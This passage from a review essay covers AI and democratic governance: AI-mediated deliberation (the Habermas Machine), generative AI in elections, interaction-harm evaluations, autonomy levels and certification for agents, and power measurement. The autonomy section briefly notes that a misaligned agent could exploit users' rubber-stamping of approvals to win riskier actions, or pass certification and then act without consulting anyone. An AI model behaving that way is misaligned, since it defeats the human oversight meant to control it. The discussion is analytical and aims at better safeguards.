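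Even with several suppliers, a company could keep its best model to itself, and a government could delay or restrict a release. Citizens could then choose among competing agents, but none would be as capable as those the companies or the state used.

Lazar and Cuéllar answer that citizens need widely available and sufficiently powerful tools, but not necessarily the best ones. That works for prosthetics, since an agent that explains a ballot measure is no less useful because a better one exists. But shields and advocates have opponents, who may be companies or governments with models that the public cannot use. Lazar and Cuéllar would also find it hard to dismiss restrictions on public access, given their own premises, because a model strong enough to defend a citizen against manipulation or cyberattack may be strong enough to carry them out.

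### A machine that drafts agreement

Lazar and Cuéllar accept that AI may help citizens find common ground, as long as it doesn't decide for them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler and colleagues, 2025) explores that use, opening with a US dispute over who should receive donated kidneys. Public consultation produced a new formula that doctors and patient groups praised, but the process took 20 years.

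Tessler and his co-authors hope AI can ease what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma. The three goals are to include as many people as possible, count them equally and have them think carefully, but most democratic methods sacrifice one of them. For example, a national vote includes everyone but requires little thought, while a citizens' assembly allows careful discussion among only a few people.

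AI mediation is the use of a language model to draft statements that people who disagree can endorse. The essay's main example is the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

1. Each participant privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
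2. A language model drafts a batch of possible group statements, for instance 32.
3. Another model uses each person's opinion to predict how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings under a ranked-choice voting rule, which stops near-identical drafts from splitting the vote.
5. Participants rank the leading drafts themselves and criticise the winner. The system then writes new drafts and they vote again.

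The participants never talk to each other. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested the procedure on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, typically in groups of five.

In one experiment they formed 75 groups and randomly picked one member of each to act as mediator. The mediators received training and were promised a bonus for statements their group preferred, but they were amateurs and had no chance to revise after criticism. Participants chose the machine's statement over the human's 56% of the time. Outside raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising opinions fairly or including the minority view.

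The groups also ended up less divided. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not rise when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. But Tessler and colleagues found a similar convergence in rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI. The AI adds speed, since it drafts in seconds a statement that takes a person several minutes.

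People with the minority view made up 29% of a divided group on average, and their opinions carried about 29% of the weight in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones. Even so, participants' opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. Participants seldom reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view, so bullying probably does not explain the shift, but the experiments cannot show that better reasons caused it.

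The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to mirror the UK population. Over three weekly one-hour sessions, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit did not change. The team found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, though a test of this size could miss a small bias. Unlike most real assemblies, this one did not hear from experts.

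To include far more people, Tessler and his co-authors suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form 100 tables of ten, and the machine would find common ground at each table, then among groups of ten tables, then among all of them. Residents could check the statement at every level. But if one person at each table holds an unusual view and every table's statement leaves it out, the view disappears after the first layer, even though 100 people hold it. Revision gives minorities extra weight, which might preserve the view, but the experiments involved only small groups. Tessler and his co-authors worry that large groups would get bland statements, and that people would struggle to tell whether a summary of 1,000 opinions had invented some of them.

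On equality, they point out that organisers can adjust the voting rule to amplify minority voices. Choosing the rule is a political decision. The predictions may also be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English, so they propose letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings.

The quality of discussion is a harder problem. The machine does not check facts, so an ill-informed group can get a well-written but ill-informed statement. An AI adviser could supply facts or help people express themselves, but it could also steer them. When money or power is at stake, participants may misstate their views to shift the draft in their favor. For these reasons, the essay treats the machine's statements as proposals that people can amend or reject.

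A commentator in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, accepted the statistics but objected that the researchers took too simple a view of deliberation. Tessler has partly conceded the point. In a discussion recorded in The GovLab's *The Peacemaking Machine*, he called the approach "minimally deliberative" and favoured combining it with ordinary conversation.

### Publics that last

Farrell and Han draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same kidney dispute, which they say lasted a decade. Tessler and his co-authors see the delay as the one serious flaw. Farrell and Han think those years of argument turned doctors, patients and donor families into a group that could accept a compromise few of them fully liked.

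Farrell and Han use the term "democratic public" for a lasting group of citizens who share concerns, act together and press their demands on those who govern. Much research on AI and democracy instead focuses on people chosen by lot who deliberate for a while and then disband. They think this leaves out the struggle for power. Losers accept an election result because they expect another chance to win, and parties and movements keep them organized until then, whereas people who meet for three online sessions have no later contest to prepare for.

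Their main example is ISAIAH, a multi-faith organisation in Minnesota that includes 46 Muslim centres and groups, 500 childcare centres, churches and rural organisers. When the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in 2022, ISAIAH's progressive Christians were furious, while many of its Muslim, rural and Black barbershop members approved. The coalition stayed together. Its leaders had practised bargaining with each other in regular meetings for years. The next year the coalition helped to pass a large package of social legislation with a one-vote majority in the state senate.

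The case shows a limit of the Habermas Machine, which handles one question at a time. ISAIAH's members disagreed about abortion but stayed together because they needed each other on other issues. A statement of common ground on abortion alone would have left out that reason.

But Farrell and Han rely on two success stories, and they admit that ISAIAH is not typical. They also note that civic associations in Weimar Germany helped the Nazis rise. Organised groups speak for their members, and choosing citizens by lot is a way to reach people who don't join. Farrell and Han offer mainly research questions about AI itself.

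The two sides are closer than they may appear. Farrell and Han call the Habermas Machine "something genuinely new in the world" and think it might help an organised coalition find shared aims. They would keep citizens' juries in a supporting role. Tessler and his co-authors grant that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other, and that their procedure does little to build trust. They also suggest using the procedure in universities and neighbourhood associations, where the same people will meet again. A trial there would test both theories better than another experiment on strangers.

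### Generative AI and elections

Simon and Altay reviewed the evidence from the 2023 and 2024 elections, where many people expected AI to do the most damage, and found little sign of it. In a study of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages in India, fewer than two dozen contained AI-generated content. The Alan Turing Institute counted 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the European and French elections combined. Meta reported that AI accounted for under 1% of the election misinformation that fact-checkers identified on its platforms. These counts omit any AI content that went undetected, and Meta had an interest in reporting a low figure, but Simon and Altay argue that a mass change in votes would have shown up in the polls.

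They give several reasons why the alarm was overstated. Political persuasion is difficult with any tool. In one experiment, 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 advertisements each over eight months, with minimal effect. For a fake to persuade voters, they have to see it and trust its source. People who want misinformation can already find plenty, and an old photograph with a false caption is often enough. Messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual voters were not significantly more persuasive than its general ones.

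Their case is weaker on conversations with chatbots. They accept that these conversations can change people's opinions, but add that the evidence comes from paid participants and that reaching voters this way is expensive. In 2025, only about 7% of people in a large international survey used AI to get news. Now that ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, cost is less of an obstacle, at least for the companies that own the chatbots.

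Some of their evidence could also soon be out of date. They argue that AI's effects in 2024 were limited partly because campaigns seldom used it to persuade anyone. Most US campaign teams kept to low-stakes tasks such as drafting emails, according to Higher Ground Labs, a Democratic-aligned group, and many staff lacked the skills to do more. Campaigns can learn those skills, and once they do, the low counts from 2024 will be a poor guide. Voters would still be hard to persuade. Simon and Altay claim only to have ruled out strong effects, and they accept that subtler ones would be hard to detect.

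A single fake could still matter in a close race. Two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, a forged recording that suggested the pro-European candidate was committing electoral fraud went viral, and a pro-Russian candidate won. Simon and Altay accept that the recording's effect is unclear, but they think distrust of institutions and existing sympathy for Russia probably explain both its popularity and the result. They worry more about restrictive voter ID laws, electoral roll purges, voter intimidation, and fake nude images used to drive women out of public life.

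## How should AI systems be tested and governed, and who holds power over them?

Much of Simon and Altay's evidence on elections came from counting fakes, which wouldn't detect a chatbot that slowly changed how someone thinks. Most safety tests would miss this too, because they grade a model's reply to a single prompt. Four of the project's essays propose new tools for testing AI systems, limiting their independence, choosing where to intervene and tracking who holds power. None of the four teams had tried out its whole proposal by the time its essay was published.

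### Harms that build up in conversation

*Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is about interaction harms, which build up over repeated exchanges between a person and an AI system. In one hypothetical example, a college student talks to an AI companion every day for months. Each reply passes the standard tests, but the student comes to depend on the companion emotionally and lets it shape their decisions.

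Single-prompt tests miss this partly because they stop too early. In an earlier study by Ibrahim, Akbulut and others, models sometimes expressed humanlike desires only after a few turns of conversation. The tests also treat all users alike, although models adapt to the person. Researchers have found that models refuse dangerous requests more or less often depending on who seems to be asking. A grader can also label a reply manipulative, but finding out whether it would influence anyone requires studying the user.

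The design that Ibrahim and colleagues propose starts from a realistic situation, a suspected cause and a way of involving people. It should produce an estimate of how a particular behaviour by the model changes what people believe, feel or do. They don't carry the student's case through these steps, but a test might go like this:

1. **Describe the use.** The student wants company, and the conversation has no set task. The essay's name for this mode is "explorative", and it separates it from modes such as handing the model a job to finish.
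2. **Name the suspected cause and effect.** Perhaps very empathetic replies make the student less willing to decide things alone. Researchers would vary the empathy, then measure reliance through questionnaires and through what the student actually does.
3. **Choose the evidence.** A controlled study could give some students a warmer version of the companion and others a cooler one for two months. Chat logs would cover far more people but could not easily show that warmth caused the change. Simulated students, played by another language model, would put nobody at risk.

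The controlled study would give the best evidence of cause, but it is the hardest to justify because, if the suspicion is right, the researchers will have made some students dependent. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend careful debriefing, and they see simulation as promising for sensitive subjects such as emotional attachment. Simulation can show what a model does over a hundred turns, but researchers still need human participants to learn how that behaviour affects people, including whether students neglect their friends. Simulated users also tend to reduce marginalised groups to stereotypes.

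Once experiments with people have linked a pattern in a model's replies to a harm, testers could search for that pattern automatically. That would make it affordable to test every new model, though the link might weaken as models change how they reply and users get used to them.

The method has precedents. Phang and co-authors (2025) studied the emotional well-being of ChatGPT users by combining an analysis of millions of conversations with repeated surveys of users. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI, one of Ibrahim's co-authors, also worked on the study. It came out before the essay, so it is evidence that such studies are feasible, not that anyone has adopted the proposal. It also depended on access to a company's logs. Researchers outside the company mostly have public collections such as WildChat, whose users volunteered their conversations and may not be typical.

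The essay developed out of *Beyond Static AI Evaluations* (2024), which applied an earlier version of the design to persuasion and overreliance. A later position paper, *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Require User-Centered Auditing* (2026), makes the related argument that static and simulated audits can miss harms that emerge as a system adapts to one person's history. If so, simulation is a poor substitute in the student's case, where months of shared history cause the problem.

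### Five levels of autonomy

Anyone testing an agent also needs to know when a person has a chance to stop it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The developer sets autonomy in this sense, unlike Lazar and Cuéllar's task-autonomy, which is about what an agent is able to do alone.

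Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability, which is how well the agent performs on tests, and from agency, which depends largely on the agent's tools. An agent with only a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while one that can browse the web and run code may check with its user at every step.

To show that autonomy is a design choice, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and request the same and change only the user's role. The user asks how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT came out in late 2022.

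| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and offers to complete lines of code | Plans and directs all the work |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, then reads reports while the user forms hypotheses and analyses data | Edits the plan and takes over any of the agent's tasks |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the research, asking which literature to explore and whether its references are reliable | Comments, pauses the agent and requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
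| 4 | Approver | Picks sources, data and a report format, stopping only for log-ins, access keys and sign-off | Approves or rejects, and supplies missing credentials |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers a finished report with charts, working around every obstacle | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off |

The best level depends on the task. Level 1 suits expert work where mistakes have serious consequences, and level 4 suits tasks with many small decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most situations, though they think it could be justified in a sealed environment or where a user's interference would make the result worse.

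Level 4 is less safe than it looks, because a user who has approved 40 log-ins may not read the next request, and the agent is then effectively at level 5. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem of rubber-stamping, and add that a misaligned agent could exploit it to win approval for riskier actions. Developers also face commercial pressure to avoid the lower levels, since customers may prefer a rival's agent that doesn't keep stopping to ask.

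The essay's main policy proposal is the autonomy certificate. A developer would submit an agent to an outside body (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) with an "autonomy case", evidence that the agent behaves at a given level of autonomy and no higher. The body would also run its own private tests. If the agent passed, the certificate would state the highest level at which it may operate with a specific set of tools in a specific environment. A change to either would require a renewal. Companies update their agents so often that renewals could become most of the work of certification.

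Feng and colleagues suggest testing agents through an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and if its success rate reaches a chosen threshold, it counts as level 5. If it falls short, a user adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until the agent passes. The least user involvement it needs to reach the threshold determines its level.

Feng and colleagues want to measure how much help an agent asks for, but this procedure largely measures how much help it needs, which depends on its capability. A reckless agent that never consults anyone and gets half its tasks wrong would fail when working alone, pass once a user corrected it, and be assigned a middling level. After its release, it would still act without asking. Examiners would have to check whether the agent stops when it should, as well as whether it succeeds.

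*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the autonomy levels but not the certificates. It required at least level 2 for inclusion among its 30 widely used agents, and recorded each agent's autonomy. Feng worked on both the levels and the index, so this is not independent adoption. The index also suggests that developers now publish little evidence that could support an autonomy case. Of 240 safety-related entries, 135 had no public information, and only four agents came with safety evaluations of their own.

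*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) builds the levels into a tool that organisations can use to rate their own agents. Levels 1 and 2 count as low risk and levels 3 and 4 as medium, while level 5 puts an agent in the high-risk tier whatever its other scores. The paper demonstrates the tool on an illustrative example. The person completing the assessment picks the agent's level, so the tool relies on the kind of self-declaration that a certificate would replace.

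Different versions of the scale are also starting to appear. At level 5, Feng's observer can only switch the agent off, but in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts the levels for regulated settings, the observer can intervene. Two companies could therefore both report level 5 but give the observer different controls. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has its own five-step scale, from "hands on" to "mind off", for what an organisation allows an agent to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) lists Feng's levels beside scales that rank agents by task performance or by their own role. Certificates would need one agreed scale, and no outside body appears to have issued any certificates so far.

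### Starting from the harm

In *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* (2026), Mulligan, Marda and Wang argue that governments and companies focus too much on the AI model and too little on what happens to people. They distinguish harms, damage that has occurred, from hazards, which make future damage more likely. In their view, current policy tends to reduce hazards one component at a time, on the assumption that harm will fall as a result.

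They compare this with Hurricane Katrina. The storm, a broken levee, weakened public services and crumbling infrastructure together caused nearly 1,400 deaths, but the response concentrated on the levee, and New Orleans got a $14.5 billion flood-control system. Their AI example is chatbot users who have suffered mental and physical harm. Developers filter out forbidden replies, but safety training loses its effect in the very long conversations some people have.

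Mulligan, Marda and Wang recommend four changes:

- Examine the AI system together with the people and institutions around it, the approach the project's organisers called sociotechnical.
- Start from a harm and work back to the hazards that contribute to it.
- Use remedies beyond technical fixes, such as staff training and changes to how an organisation works.
- Give outsiders a share of the work, choosing them for their independence, representativeness, expertise and practical capacity.

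A policymaker would begin by choosing a harm and mapping everyone and everything that contributes to it. The result should be a set of interventions, each assigned to whoever is best placed to carry it out.

Their example is image-based sexual abuse, which includes sharing someone's intimate pictures without consent and using AI to fake them. A purely model-centred policy would have developers train their models to refuse requests for fake pictures. That would not stop people from sharing real photographs or using a different model to make fakes.

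Mulligan, Marda and Wang propose that the companies that compile training data, rather than each model developer, remove abusive images from it, because cleaning a dataset once protects every model trained on it. These companies would check their collections against databases run by StopNCII and Take It Down, nonprofits that work with victims. Model developers would still filter what their models produce, but groups representing victims would help define abuse, and outside auditors would check the results. Payment companies would stop serving businesses that sell the images, and search engines would remove the images from their results. A separate 2025 US law, the Take It Down Act, already requires platforms to set up a process for removing such images when a victim reports them.

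Much of this response existed before the essay, since several AI and payment companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration in 2024. So the case shows that the framework can describe a sensible policy, but it is weak evidence that the framework would lead officials to one. The case also suits the framework, because victims can often point to the image that harmed them. Officials cannot wait for reports of harm from an engineered epidemic, and restricting a dangerous model might be the best way to prevent it. Mulligan, Marda and Wang allow for harms that people can only anticipate, and they accept that testing models is necessary. But they don't explain how to divide a limited budget among the possible interventions, and when a dozen organisations share a job, each may leave it to the others.

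They also propose that companies using AI assess only the risks of their own uses, so someone else must look for dangers that span multiple companies. Public bodies are the obvious candidates, but the essay cites research by Stein and co-authors, who estimate that auditing advanced models could take hundreds of employees in a jurisdiction the size of the European Union or the United States.

Parts of the approach are already in use. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children keeps a shared database of digital fingerprints of child sexual abuse material. Its experts decide what belongs there, and platforms use the fingerprints to remove copies automatically. The research institute Data & Society ran a pilot with the city of San José on a computer-vision system, which led the city to compare several suppliers. Both efforts began before the essay appeared. The Institute for Law & AI's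 *Mapping AI Policy* (2026) includes the similar principle that policy works better the more precisely officials identify the harm and who is best placed to prevent it. This suggests agreement among specialists, but no government is known to have adopted the model itself.

### Measuring who has power

In September 2025, Rachel Kim, Blaine Kuehnert, Seth Lazar, Ranjit Singh and Hoda Heidari proposed an AI Power Disparity Index, which would track differences in how much power the main groups involved in AI have over one another. For example, a victims' group may know better than anyone what counts as abuse but be unable to make a developer listen.

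The index builds on the work of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who in 1957 defined one actor's power over another as the ability to make the other do what it would not otherwise do. It adopts the wording of a later book by Dahl and Bruce Stinebrickner, which requires the second actor's behaviour to move in the direction the first one wants. This excludes side effects. If a developer retires an old model and unintentionally ruins a small company that relied on it, the developer has not exercised power in this sense. The index is therefore better suited to showing who controls AI than who is harmed by it.

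An invented example shows what the index would record. A small firm sells political campaigns a leaflet-writing tool that runs on another company's model, and the model's developer wants the firm to stop serving campaigns.

- **Bases** are the resources behind the developer's power, here its model and its computers.
- **Means** are the ways it uses them, such as a threat to cut off access.
- **Scope** is the behaviour it can affect, here the firm's choice of customers.
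- **Degree** is the change in probability. If there was a 5% chance that the firm would drop campaigns anyway, and the threat raises it to 85%, the degree is 80 percentage points.
- **Domain** is the number or importance of the actors affected, say 2,000 firms that use the same model.
- **Cost to the developer** is close to nothing, since it only has to change its terms of use.
- **Cost to the firm** is its income from campaigns if it complies, or six months of rebuilding on another model if it refuses.

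Kim and her co-authors describe the last item inconsistently. Their text refers to the cost of complying, but their diagram's caption refers to the cost of refusing. A high cost of refusing strengthens the developer, while a high cost of complying gives the firm a reason to resist, so the index would need to record both.

Suppose a good open-weight model appears and the firm can switch to it in a week. The developer has the same resources and makes the same threat, but the chance that the firm obeys might rise only to 25%. The developer's degree of power falls from 80 points to 20, a change that would not show up in an index of money and computers. This kind of dependence is common. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents they studied relied on three families of models, GPT, Claude and Gemini.

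The index as first sketched would also miss this relation, because it puts the developer and the leaflet firm in the same group, the technology sector. The other three groups are academia, civil society and government. Kim and her co-authors call the groups a starting point and suggest that the final version could split the technology sector into ten.

They would settle such choices, and the choice of indicators, through a version of the Delphi method, a way of drawing a shared judgement from experts. Organisers would recruit people from all four groups, starting with their own contacts and then correcting any imbalance. The first round would be an open discussion of whether the plan is workable. Later rounds would use surveys and interviews to decide what to measure and where to find the data. After each round, participants would see a summary of the answers and could revise their own, until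 the answers stopped changing.

Anonymity should keep a famous company scientist from intimidating a community organiser. But technology companies would still have a conflict of interest, because they would help choose the measures of their own power and hold much of the data. Participants' answers may also stabilise only because they have settled on whatever nobody objects to.

A standard handbook from the OECD and the European Commission's research centre sets out ten steps for building an index, and the paper completes only the first, the theoretical framework. The remaining steps include collecting data, filling gaps in it, converting measures to a common scale, weighting them and testing the results. By late 2026 nobody appeared to have run the Delphi rounds or published a score.

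Kim and her co-authors agree with critics that no single number can capture an actor's total power. They plan to publish a profile of each actor, separate scores for each relation and a written report. Yet they also want their work to have the influence of famous single-number indices, such as the Human Development Index, and they leave open the option of combining the scores.

Combining the scores for bases and means would be risky because the ranking could depend on how they are weighted. Suppose developer X scores 9 for bases and 3 for means, while developer Y scores 5 and 6. With equal weights, X leads by 6 to 5.5. If means count double, Y leads by about 5.7 to 5, though neither company has changed. A base such as a data centre and a means such as a threat to cut off access have no common unit. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which US competition authorities use to judge how concentrated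 a market is, avoids this problem because it is calculated from market shares, which all have the same unit.

A single overall score would attract more attention than separate scores, but whoever set the weights would largely decide the ranking. The separate scores would also be more useful. A regulator hearing the leaflet firm's complaint would need to know how long it takes to switch models, which the developer's overall score would not show.
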